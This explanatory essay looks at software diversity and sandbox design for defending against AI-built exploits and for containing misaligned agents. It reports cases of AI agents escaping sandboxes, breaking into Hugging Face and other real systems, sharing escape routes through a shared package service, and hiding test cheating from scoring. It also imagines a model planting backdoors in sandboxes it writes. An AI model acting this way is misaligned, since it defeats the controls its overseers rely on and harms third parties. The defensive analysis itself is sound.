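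The second test used 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret. The models worked from the old and new binaries, an approximate reconstruction of the old source code, a list of the functions that differed, and Microsoft's short public description of each flaw. They could also try their attacks on a machine running the vulnerable version. Starting from an ordinary user account, Mythos Preview gained full control through eight of the flaws, while the other models produced no working exploits. Mythos Preview's model use cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit.

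These exploits alone would not take over a stranger's computer. The Firefox test left out the browser's other defenses, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The times are for the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and the 12-hour figure appears to hold only if the model works on all the flaws at once. Mythos Preview also failed to exploit ten of the Firefox flaws and thirteen of the Windows ones.

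*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Anthropic report, gives similar costs. One exploit for a known flaw in the Linux kernel cost under $1,000 and took half a day. Another cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. Mythos Preview had picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. On a set of Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

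Outsiders disagreed about how unusual Mythos Preview was. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* points out that other models also find vulnerabilities well, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Both can be right, because a model may be good at finding flaws without being able to exploit them.

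On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two newer AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though nobody had planted a flaw in it. That result doesn't give a price per exploit, but $2,000 may already be too high an estimate.

### Two thousand dollars in the profit model

In the earlier example of 100,000 machines worth $1 each, cutting the cost of the first exploit to $2,000 raised the break-even number from 26 variants to 50. However, that $2,000 is the cost of building a new exploit from a patch. None of these experiments measured the cost of adapting a working exploit to another variant. The table therefore covers several possible adaptation costs, with the first exploit still at $2,000 and the defender still paying $100 per variant.

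| Cost of adapting to one more variant | Variants needed | Machines per variant | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 50 | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | 99 | about 1,010 | $9,900 |
| $200 | 491 | about 204 | $49,100 |
| $20 | 4,901 | about 20 | $490,100 |

In the first row, the attacker has to pay for a completely new exploit every time, and diversity looks like good value for the defender. It looks much worse if each variant also needs a $2,000 security review, because reviewing 50 variants would cost $100,000, the total value of the machines to the attacker.

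Which row is realistic depends on what differs between the variants. If only the memory layout differs, adapting can take almost no extra work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The test ran each exploit against several random memory layouts, so an exploit that relied on fixed addresses would fail. Mythos Preview still gained control through 21 of the flaws. Once such an exploit exists, using it on a machine with another layout takes only the time to run it.

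Recompiling a program changes more than its layout, and Carlini and colleagues expect that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break their two published exploits. This is the closest these reports come to evidence on adaptation. It suggests that defenders can easily break an exploit, but nobody measured what it would cost an attacker to repair one. The repair would probably cost well under the $1,000 or $2,000 each exploit originally cost, because the flaw and the general plan of attack would stay the same.

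A rewrite may remove the flaw altogether, so the attacker has to find another one, which is sometimes easy. In a second test that Cheng and colleagues describe, models had two hours to exploit a particular flaw in each of 898 tasks, with optional defenses switched off. Mythos Preview broke in on 226 tasks, but on 69 of those it used a different flaw from the assigned one, so removing the assigned flaw would not have stopped the attack.

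Adaptation time also matters for moving-target defense. If an attacker needs 12 hours to adapt an exploit and the defender changes variants once a month, the exploit works for about 98 percent of the month. To keep ahead of that attacker, the defender would have to deploy new, fully checked variants at least twice a day.

### Friction and hard barriers

Some defenses make an attack tedious without making it impossible. Carlini and colleagues expect these to become considerably weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. They expect defenses that impose "hard barriers" to remain important, such as kernel address randomization and a rule that memory can't be both writable and executable.

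Address randomization is a hard barrier in the sense that attackers need an extra flaw to get past it, though many attacks have succeeded. The report that calls it a hard barrier also describes nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws to take full control, in at least one case using the first flaw to get past the randomization. How much randomization helps depends on how many usable flaws the program has, and models are finding a lot of them.

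Attacks over a network provide some evidence that layered defenses still work. Mythos Preview found many Linux kernel flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did build an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a FreeBSD file server. FreeBSD doesn't randomize its kernel's address, which made the attack easier. Linux and FreeBSD differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish how much randomization contributed to the different results.

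An AI-written variant is a hard barrier to an exploit only if it removes the flaw that the exploit uses. If it keeps the flaw in slightly different code, it only adds friction, because the attacker can still adapt the exploit, which models can do cheaply. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's working rewrites remained open to attacks on the original flaw. They would have added friction at best, and the original exploit would probably have worked on some of them without changes.

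This is another reason to prefer changes that remove whole classes of flaws. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to memory-safe languages and adding defenses that block many exploits at once. These languages aren't a complete barrier either. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a section of a program that used a memory-safe language's unsafe operations, though it couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit.

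### Keeping the variants secret

In the Anthropic tests, the models could study the program, run it as often as they liked and see exactly how it crashed. Attackers may not have that much access. If a company runs its software only on its own servers, outsiders can send requests and read the replies but can't examine the code. Adapting an exploit to a variant they can't see should take more work.

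This doesn't apply to browsers, phones, firewalls or anything else an attacker can download or buy. If a company gives each customer one of 26 variants at random, an attacker needs an average of about 100 downloads to collect them all. Under localdeity's scheme of two versions per function, 20 copies would have a 98 percent chance of containing both versions of all 10,000 functions. The attacker still wouldn't know which combination a particular victim had.

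Even on a hosted service, some attacks don't require the code, as Bittau and colleagues demonstrated. A theft of the code could also expose every variant at once, because the company probably keeps them in one place, and an intruder or a dishonest employee who can copy one can copy the rest. The Windows results suggest that a capable model would need only the binaries. In the profit model, the attacker pays for the theft only once, however many variants there are. If the theft costs $50,000, the first exploit $2,000 and each adaptation $200, the defender needs 241 variants instead of 491, but only until the theft happens. The company would then have to write and check all 241 programs again, which takes far longer than the few minutes needed to replace a stolen password.

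### Noticing failed attempts

An attacker who doesn't know which variant a server runs will try exploits that fail, and the defender may notice. Suppose there are 26 variants and the attacker has a working exploit for each. Trying them in random order takes an average of 12.5 failures before one works, whereas in a monoculture the first attempt would work. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of alerting the defender, the defender has about a 64 percent chance of detecting the attack before the first server is compromised.

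The NCSC calls current AI-driven attacks noisy, or easy to notice, but warns that later tools may be stealthier, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Models can also make exploits more reliable, which matters because, as Cheng and colleagues note, an attacker may get only one attempt at a target. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits depended on luck.

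An attacker who has the code can avoid most failures by practicing on private copies. The attacker may also learn from them how to tell the variants apart, for example by their error messages or response times, and might then need only a few ordinary-looking requests to choose the right exploit. The defender could try to make every variant respond identically, but this is hard with separately written programs.

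Detection also matters less to attackers who don't mind being seen, such as those who repeatedly attacked PHP servers in October. If the defender can't block such attacks or fix the flaw quickly, detecting them doesn't protect the servers.

### Hiding a fix among other changes

Diversity might also slow attackers at the start by making patch diffing harder. The Anthropic tests provide little evidence on this, because the models received the fix by itself in the Firefox test and a list of changed functions in the Windows test. If developers also rewrote or recompiled the rest of the program for every release, such a list would include nearly every function.

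Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and a fix changes five of them. Normally the attacker has to examine only those five, but if every function changes, the attacker has to examine all 10,000. If a model can compare the old and new versions of a function for ten cents, this adds $1,000 to the cost of the first exploit, raising it from $2,000 to $3,000. If adapting the exploit to each further variant costs $200, the number of variants the defender needs falls only from 491 to 486. The search can also be quick, because many copies of the model can work at once.

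The comparison could be harder than this example assumes, because a model might miss a security fix among thousands of harmless differences and waste money on false leads. But the attacker can give up on the patch and look for a new flaw. Carlini and colleagues ran a thousand searches of the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash machines. Few of those findings would necessarily let an attacker take over a machine, but the price gives a rough idea of how much hiding a fix could be worth.

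None of this works against someone who can read the source code as developers change it. Mozilla publishes each Firefox fix before releasing the version that contains it, and the median gap for the patches in the test was 19 days. Xiao and colleagues say Mythos Preview could have produced its first exploit within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before the repaired browser came out. Mozilla could disguise fixes by mixing unrelated changes into the public source code, but its own reviewers would then have trouble seeing what each change did.

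Releasing fixes faster works whether or not the attacker has the source, and Mozilla has moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Maintaining variants makes fast releases harder. Repairing 26 variants took 52 hours in the earlier example, while the first Firefox exploit took less than an hour.

The number of fixes is also rising. NCSC chief Richard Horne said the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). With 26 separately rewritten kernels, somebody would have to check each kernel for each of those flaws, up to 26,000 checks a month. A model could do most of them, but any flaw it missed would remain unpatched in that variant.

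### What attackers are doing now

Attackers can also vary their own programs so that security software doesn't recognize them. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 versions of a program that steals files. Each working version cost $0.41 on average, or $0.73 when they told the model to avoid repeating its earlier designs. The versions varied widely, but the model always connected the program's parts the same way, and a single detection rule based on those connections caught all 200. The researchers warn that programs written as one piece could be harder to catch. Defenders' variants may have the same weakness, since parts that must work together leave less room for differences.

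Most AI-assisted attacks so far have been less sophisticated than the exploits in Anthropic's tests. In early November, UK officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, according to Martin, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true because the attackers were mostly using old weaknesses. They combined freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

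According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses were new, and ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Its examples were a forgotten key and an unprotected programming interface, which attackers can now find in minutes. Rewriting the software would do little about either, since every variant would accept the same key and leave the same interface open.

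## Containing misaligned agents

An AI agent that attacks the system it runs on has an advantage over an outside attacker because it can already run commands there. Developers usually have agents work in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep them from affecting anything outside it. The sandbox matters most if an agent is misaligned, meaning that it acts on goals its developers and users did not intend. Language models can rewrite sandbox code too, so a developer who runs thousands of agents could give them different sandboxes.

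### What holds an agent in

An agent's commands run on a real or simulated computer inside a sandbox. The language model behind the agent usually runs on separate servers.

Many sandboxes are containers, which are groups of programs that the kernel lets access only some of the machine's files, programs and network connections. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so an agent that takes over the kernel can reach them all.

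A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called the virtual machine monitor supplies the virtual machine with simulated hardware and confines it to its own part of the real machine's memory. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the monitor to reach the real machine.

Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, the flaw let a hostile virtual machine write to memory outside its own, and an attacker could easily have used it to crash the host machine. Every virtual machine monitor needs some of the unsafe operations that allow such flaws, because hardware works with raw memory addresses. A rewrite would need them too, and might use a different one incorrectly.

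Network rules determine which other computers the agent can contact, and credentials such as passwords and access keys determine what it can do there. Both depend mostly on settings. An agent with an open connection and a valid key can do harm without exploiting a software flaw.

### One escape for every copy

Developers often run many copies of one agent in identical sandboxes. The sandboxes are a software monoculture, and the agents that might attack them are identical too.

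In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Within four hours, they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test.

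On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine running its sandbox. OpenAI found that a second agent independently gained the same access later that night. Identical sandboxes can therefore fail more than once even if the agents never communicate, because copies of one model are likely to try similar things.

These agents communicated through a service that their sandboxes shared for installing software packages. They used it to leave each other messages, including ways to reach the internet, so an agent that was stuck could use another agent's discovery.

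Communication between agents in identical sandboxes can greatly increase the number that escape. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. One agent escapes on average if they can't communicate. If they can, a single success frees all 1,000, so an average of 632 escape.

Dividing the agents equally among 20 variants, each with a different flaw that is just as hard to find, lowers the average number of escapes from 632 to 49. The chance that at least one agent gets out is still 63 percent, but each discovery helps only the 50 agents in the same variant. The reduction would be smaller if the agents could easily adapt an escape to the other variants. Cutting off communication between agents lowers the average to one without rewriting any code.

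The benefit also depends on how much harm a single agent can do. If every sandbox can reach the same secret, the attacker needs to breach only one, so adding variants can raise the risk, as in the earlier example of the copied signing key.

### An attacker that ignores the cost

In the profit model, attackers stop when an attack costs more than it earns. But an agent's developer pays for its computing. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would require more.

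A criminal would probably have moved on to an easier target. The break-even number of variants matters little for an agent, which is limited in practice by the time and computing its developer allows. In four similar incidents at Anthropic, single runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, far longer than Mythos Preview needed for its first Firefox exploit.

Repeated attempts also make a single weak variant more dangerous. Suppose an agent can break out of only one of 50 variants, and each run uses a variant picked at random. The agent has a 2 percent chance of getting the weak variant in one run, but an 87 percent chance of getting it at least once in 100 runs. If the developer instead keeps a project on the same variant for all 100 runs, the chance stays at 2 percent. Changing variants often can therefore help an agent that keeps trying until it gets a weak one, even though it hinders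 an attacker who needs time to adapt.

An agent can also study the sandbox from inside and may work out which variant it is in. It usually can't read the virtual machine monitor's program file, which is stored outside the virtual machine, so secrecy could protect a private sandbox better than it protects a browser that anyone can download. Most of that advantage disappears if the sandbox is open source, because the agent's model may have seen the code in training.

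As with outside attackers, diversity should make some escape attempts fail visibly. If the developer ends the run after any unexplained crash, an agent that tries the wrong exploit gets no second attempt in that run.

But somebody has to recognize the warning and act on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, and staff traced it to agents that were exchanging messages through the package service during a hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents in a hacking test are expected to attack things, so a real escape attempt is harder to recognize there than it would be from an agent formatting spreadsheets.

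The incident also tested whether replacing software removes an attacker. After the agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, canceled the agents' credentials and later rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' messages. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI had trained these agents while the earlier message board existed, so they may have learned to look for such a channel. Rebuilding a system cuts off an agent's access but leaves what the model learned in training unchanged.

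### Failures that rewriting would not fix

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during testing and broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic found them by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords.

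Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four happened in environments built by the same outside partner. The sandbox code hadn't failed in any of them, so rewriting it while keeping the same settings would have left the same connection open. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

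The company first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. Leaving a connection open and relying on the agent not to use it would therefore be unwise.

In OpenAI's incident, many sandboxes were configured with the same credential for the package service, and the agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any vulnerability. They later exploited several flaws in the service itself, and rewriting the service's code might have removed those flaws.

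Configuration mistakes also caused most of the problems that Anthropic found in its own sandboxes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review of recent internal tests found no case in which a model broke through a sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had used various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

Sandbox code sometimes fails. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated low in severity. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that a pre-release OpenAI model also escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

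Newer models seem less likely to reach outside their sandboxes. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But if every task carried a 3.1 percent chance, 100 tasks would still have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such case. Real sandboxes should be stronger than the one in the test, so this isn't a forecast.

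Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. It is also better at finding flaws, having rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

### When the model writes its own sandbox

A developer who wants 26 versions of a sandbox would probably ask the best available model to write them. That model may be the same one the sandbox has to contain, or a closely related one.

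If the contained model also wrote the sandbox, it might know where to look for mistakes. It could write a few sample sandboxes and attack them, much as Kordonsky and colleagues used sample websites to predict a model's flaws. It could then try the successful attacks on the real sandbox, without needing to recognize that sandbox's code as its own work.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that a model can exploit a mistake it didn't notice while writing, since agents that reviewed their own vulnerable code usually found the flaw.

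Having a different model write the sandbox should help, but models repeat many of each other's security mistakes. Review by several models also leaves gaps. Pogorelec cites an unnamed security firm's report that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were ones that every other frontier model it tested had missed. If Mythos is the model inside the sandbox, the developer should worry most about those bugs.

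A misaligned model could also deliberately put the same hidden flaw into all 26 variants to escape containment. The theory of coincident failure doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that programmers make their mistakes without coordinating. The input that triggers the flaw would work on every variant, however different the rest of the code was. Comparing the variants would not reveal the flaw, because they would all behave the same way.

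There is little evidence that current models do this. Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception when it assessed Mythos 5.1. But some of the agents in OpenAI's tests tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scoring program, in some cases by injecting malicious code into the container where the program ran. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its scoring and monitoring systems relied on. Those agents were trying to raise their scores, and a model asked to write a sandbox for its own tests might weaken it for a similar reason.

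A simple precaution is never to run a model in a sandbox written by that model or a closely related one. The developer can still use the contained model to test the sandbox. Anthropic asks its partners to have a model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before a test begins, and then try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. This uses the model's skill, but a misaligned model might not report everything it found. The developer could hide a few known flaws in the sandbox and check whether the model reports them, although a model that reports those flaws might still conceal one that is more useful for escaping.

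### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Reviewing source code isn't enough if the tools that process it can't be trusted. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler could hide an attack. He altered a C compiler so that it inserted a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source code. Both could then be removed from the source code, and the compiler would still add them to each new version of itself.

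Thompson could then restore the original source code, and every new compiler built from it with the altered compiler would still contain the attack. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* recounts that the victims didn't notice even when they examined the machine code, because the compiler had also tampered with the tool they used to read it. If one such compiler builds all of a developer's sandboxes, it can put a back door into every variant, no matter who wrote the source code.

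*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect this attack with an independent compiler. Suppose a developer has a compiler, A, the source code that supposedly produced it, and an unrelated compiler, T. In the simplest case, an earlier copy of A built A from that same source code. The check has three steps.

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result is a new compiler, B.
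2. Use B to compile A's source code again. The result is another compiler, C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B's machine code will differ from A's, because T and A translate programs differently. But if A has not been tampered with, A and B come from the same source code and must translate programs by the same rules. Given A's source code, they should produce identical output, so C should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, B and C will be clean, so A will differ from C.

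A mismatch can occur without tampering, for example because some compilers include the current time in their output. The developer first has to make the process exactly repeatable, and T has to compile A's source code correctly. Wheeler lists demonstrations on the small C compiler Tinycc, a Lisp compiler and the widely used compiler GCC.

The method mainly assumes that T doesn't contain the same attack. T can be slow, have bugs that don't affect this job, or even contain a different attack that doesn't affect the check. This is a much weaker requirement than requiring a perfectly trustworthy compiler, and the developer can repeat the check with several different compilers. An old compiler would be a good choice when the suspected attacker is an AI model, since a model from 2026 can't have tampered with an authentic disc from 2010.

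The developer also has to trust the computer that runs the check and the program that compares the results. In a mailing-list discussion of Wheeler's work, Evron (2009) pointed out that one can keep asking what to trust, up and down the chain, until something has to be taken on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined broadly enough to include other components. This extends the check to more of the system but always leaves something outside it.

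Diverse double-compiling would help if an agent had tampered with the tools that build its sandbox. It can establish that a program matches its source code, so that people and other models can look for planted flaws by reading the source. It doesn't show whether the source is safe, so it would miss a flaw that a model had planted there. A developer also couldn't check a rewriting model in the same way, because the method relies on two honest compilers built from the same source code producing identical output. Two honest models given the same specification will write different programs, so a difference between them wouldn't be evidence of tampering.

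### Variants and simpler defenses

Developers often gain more security for their effort by shrinking a sandbox than by writing several large variants of it. If code has one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines, a 100,000-line sandbox has ten. Cutting it to 20,000 lines leaves two flaws for any agent to exploit. Writing five variants of the original gives the developer 50 flaws to find and repair, and each agent still faces a sandbox with ten.

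A small program is also easier to verify formally, which means proving mathematically that it follows its specification on every input. Researchers have done this for seL4, a kernel of roughly 10,000 lines. A separate program can check a proof no matter who wrote it, so even a misaligned model could supply the code and the proof. The developer still has to trust the proof checker, the hardware and the specification. For example, proving that a sandbox enforces its network rules won't contain an agent if one of those rules allows access to the whole internet.

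Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the access its task requires. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default and allow only the connection to the model. It also asks them to keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox and check the settings before every test. These measures require no new sandbox code and protect every agent at once.

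Physical separation goes further by putting the agents on machines with no connection to outside networks. An agent that exploits a flaw in the virtual machine monitor then gains control of a machine that can't reach the internet. The servers that run the model also have to be on the isolated network, and someone has to copy in any software packages the agents need. This makes physical separation better suited to the riskiest tests than to everyday work.

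The table compares how much some of these measures might have helped in the 2026 incidents. The entries are judgments based on the companies' accounts, since nobody has tested the alternatives.

| Measure | Anthropic's open connections | OpenAI's shared package service |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten sandboxes with the same settings | No help | Little help, since every sandbox could still reach the service |
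| A different package service for each group of agents | No help | Might have limited how far one discovery spread |
| A separate, read-only credential for each run | No help | Would have made it harder to leave messages |
| No outside connections, with a check before each test | Would have prevented all four | Would have closed this route |

Diversity is most useful when different programs form successive barriers. An agent in a container inside a virtual machine has to get past the kernel and then the virtual machine monitor. If each has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw the agent can exploit, and the flaws are independent, there is a 0.04 percent chance that the agent can pass both. If the two can share flaws, the chance could be as high as 2 percent. It therefore makes sense to have different people or models write the two barriers. OpenAI likewise recommends several overlapping,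 independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them.

Successive barriers can still fail. In one case Carlini and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to get past both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In OpenAI's incident, the second agent to take over its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, but the network rules blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which those rules allowed it to use.

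Variants that run side by side, each holding different agents, can limit how far one escape spreads, but they don't add a barrier. Each is also another program that might contain a serious flaw and will need repairs. N-variant execution does require an agent to defeat several variants at once, but the program that compares them is also exposed to attack. A component installed for security can become the weak point. OpenAI used its own package service partly so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public package sites directly, and that service became the agents' main route to the internet.
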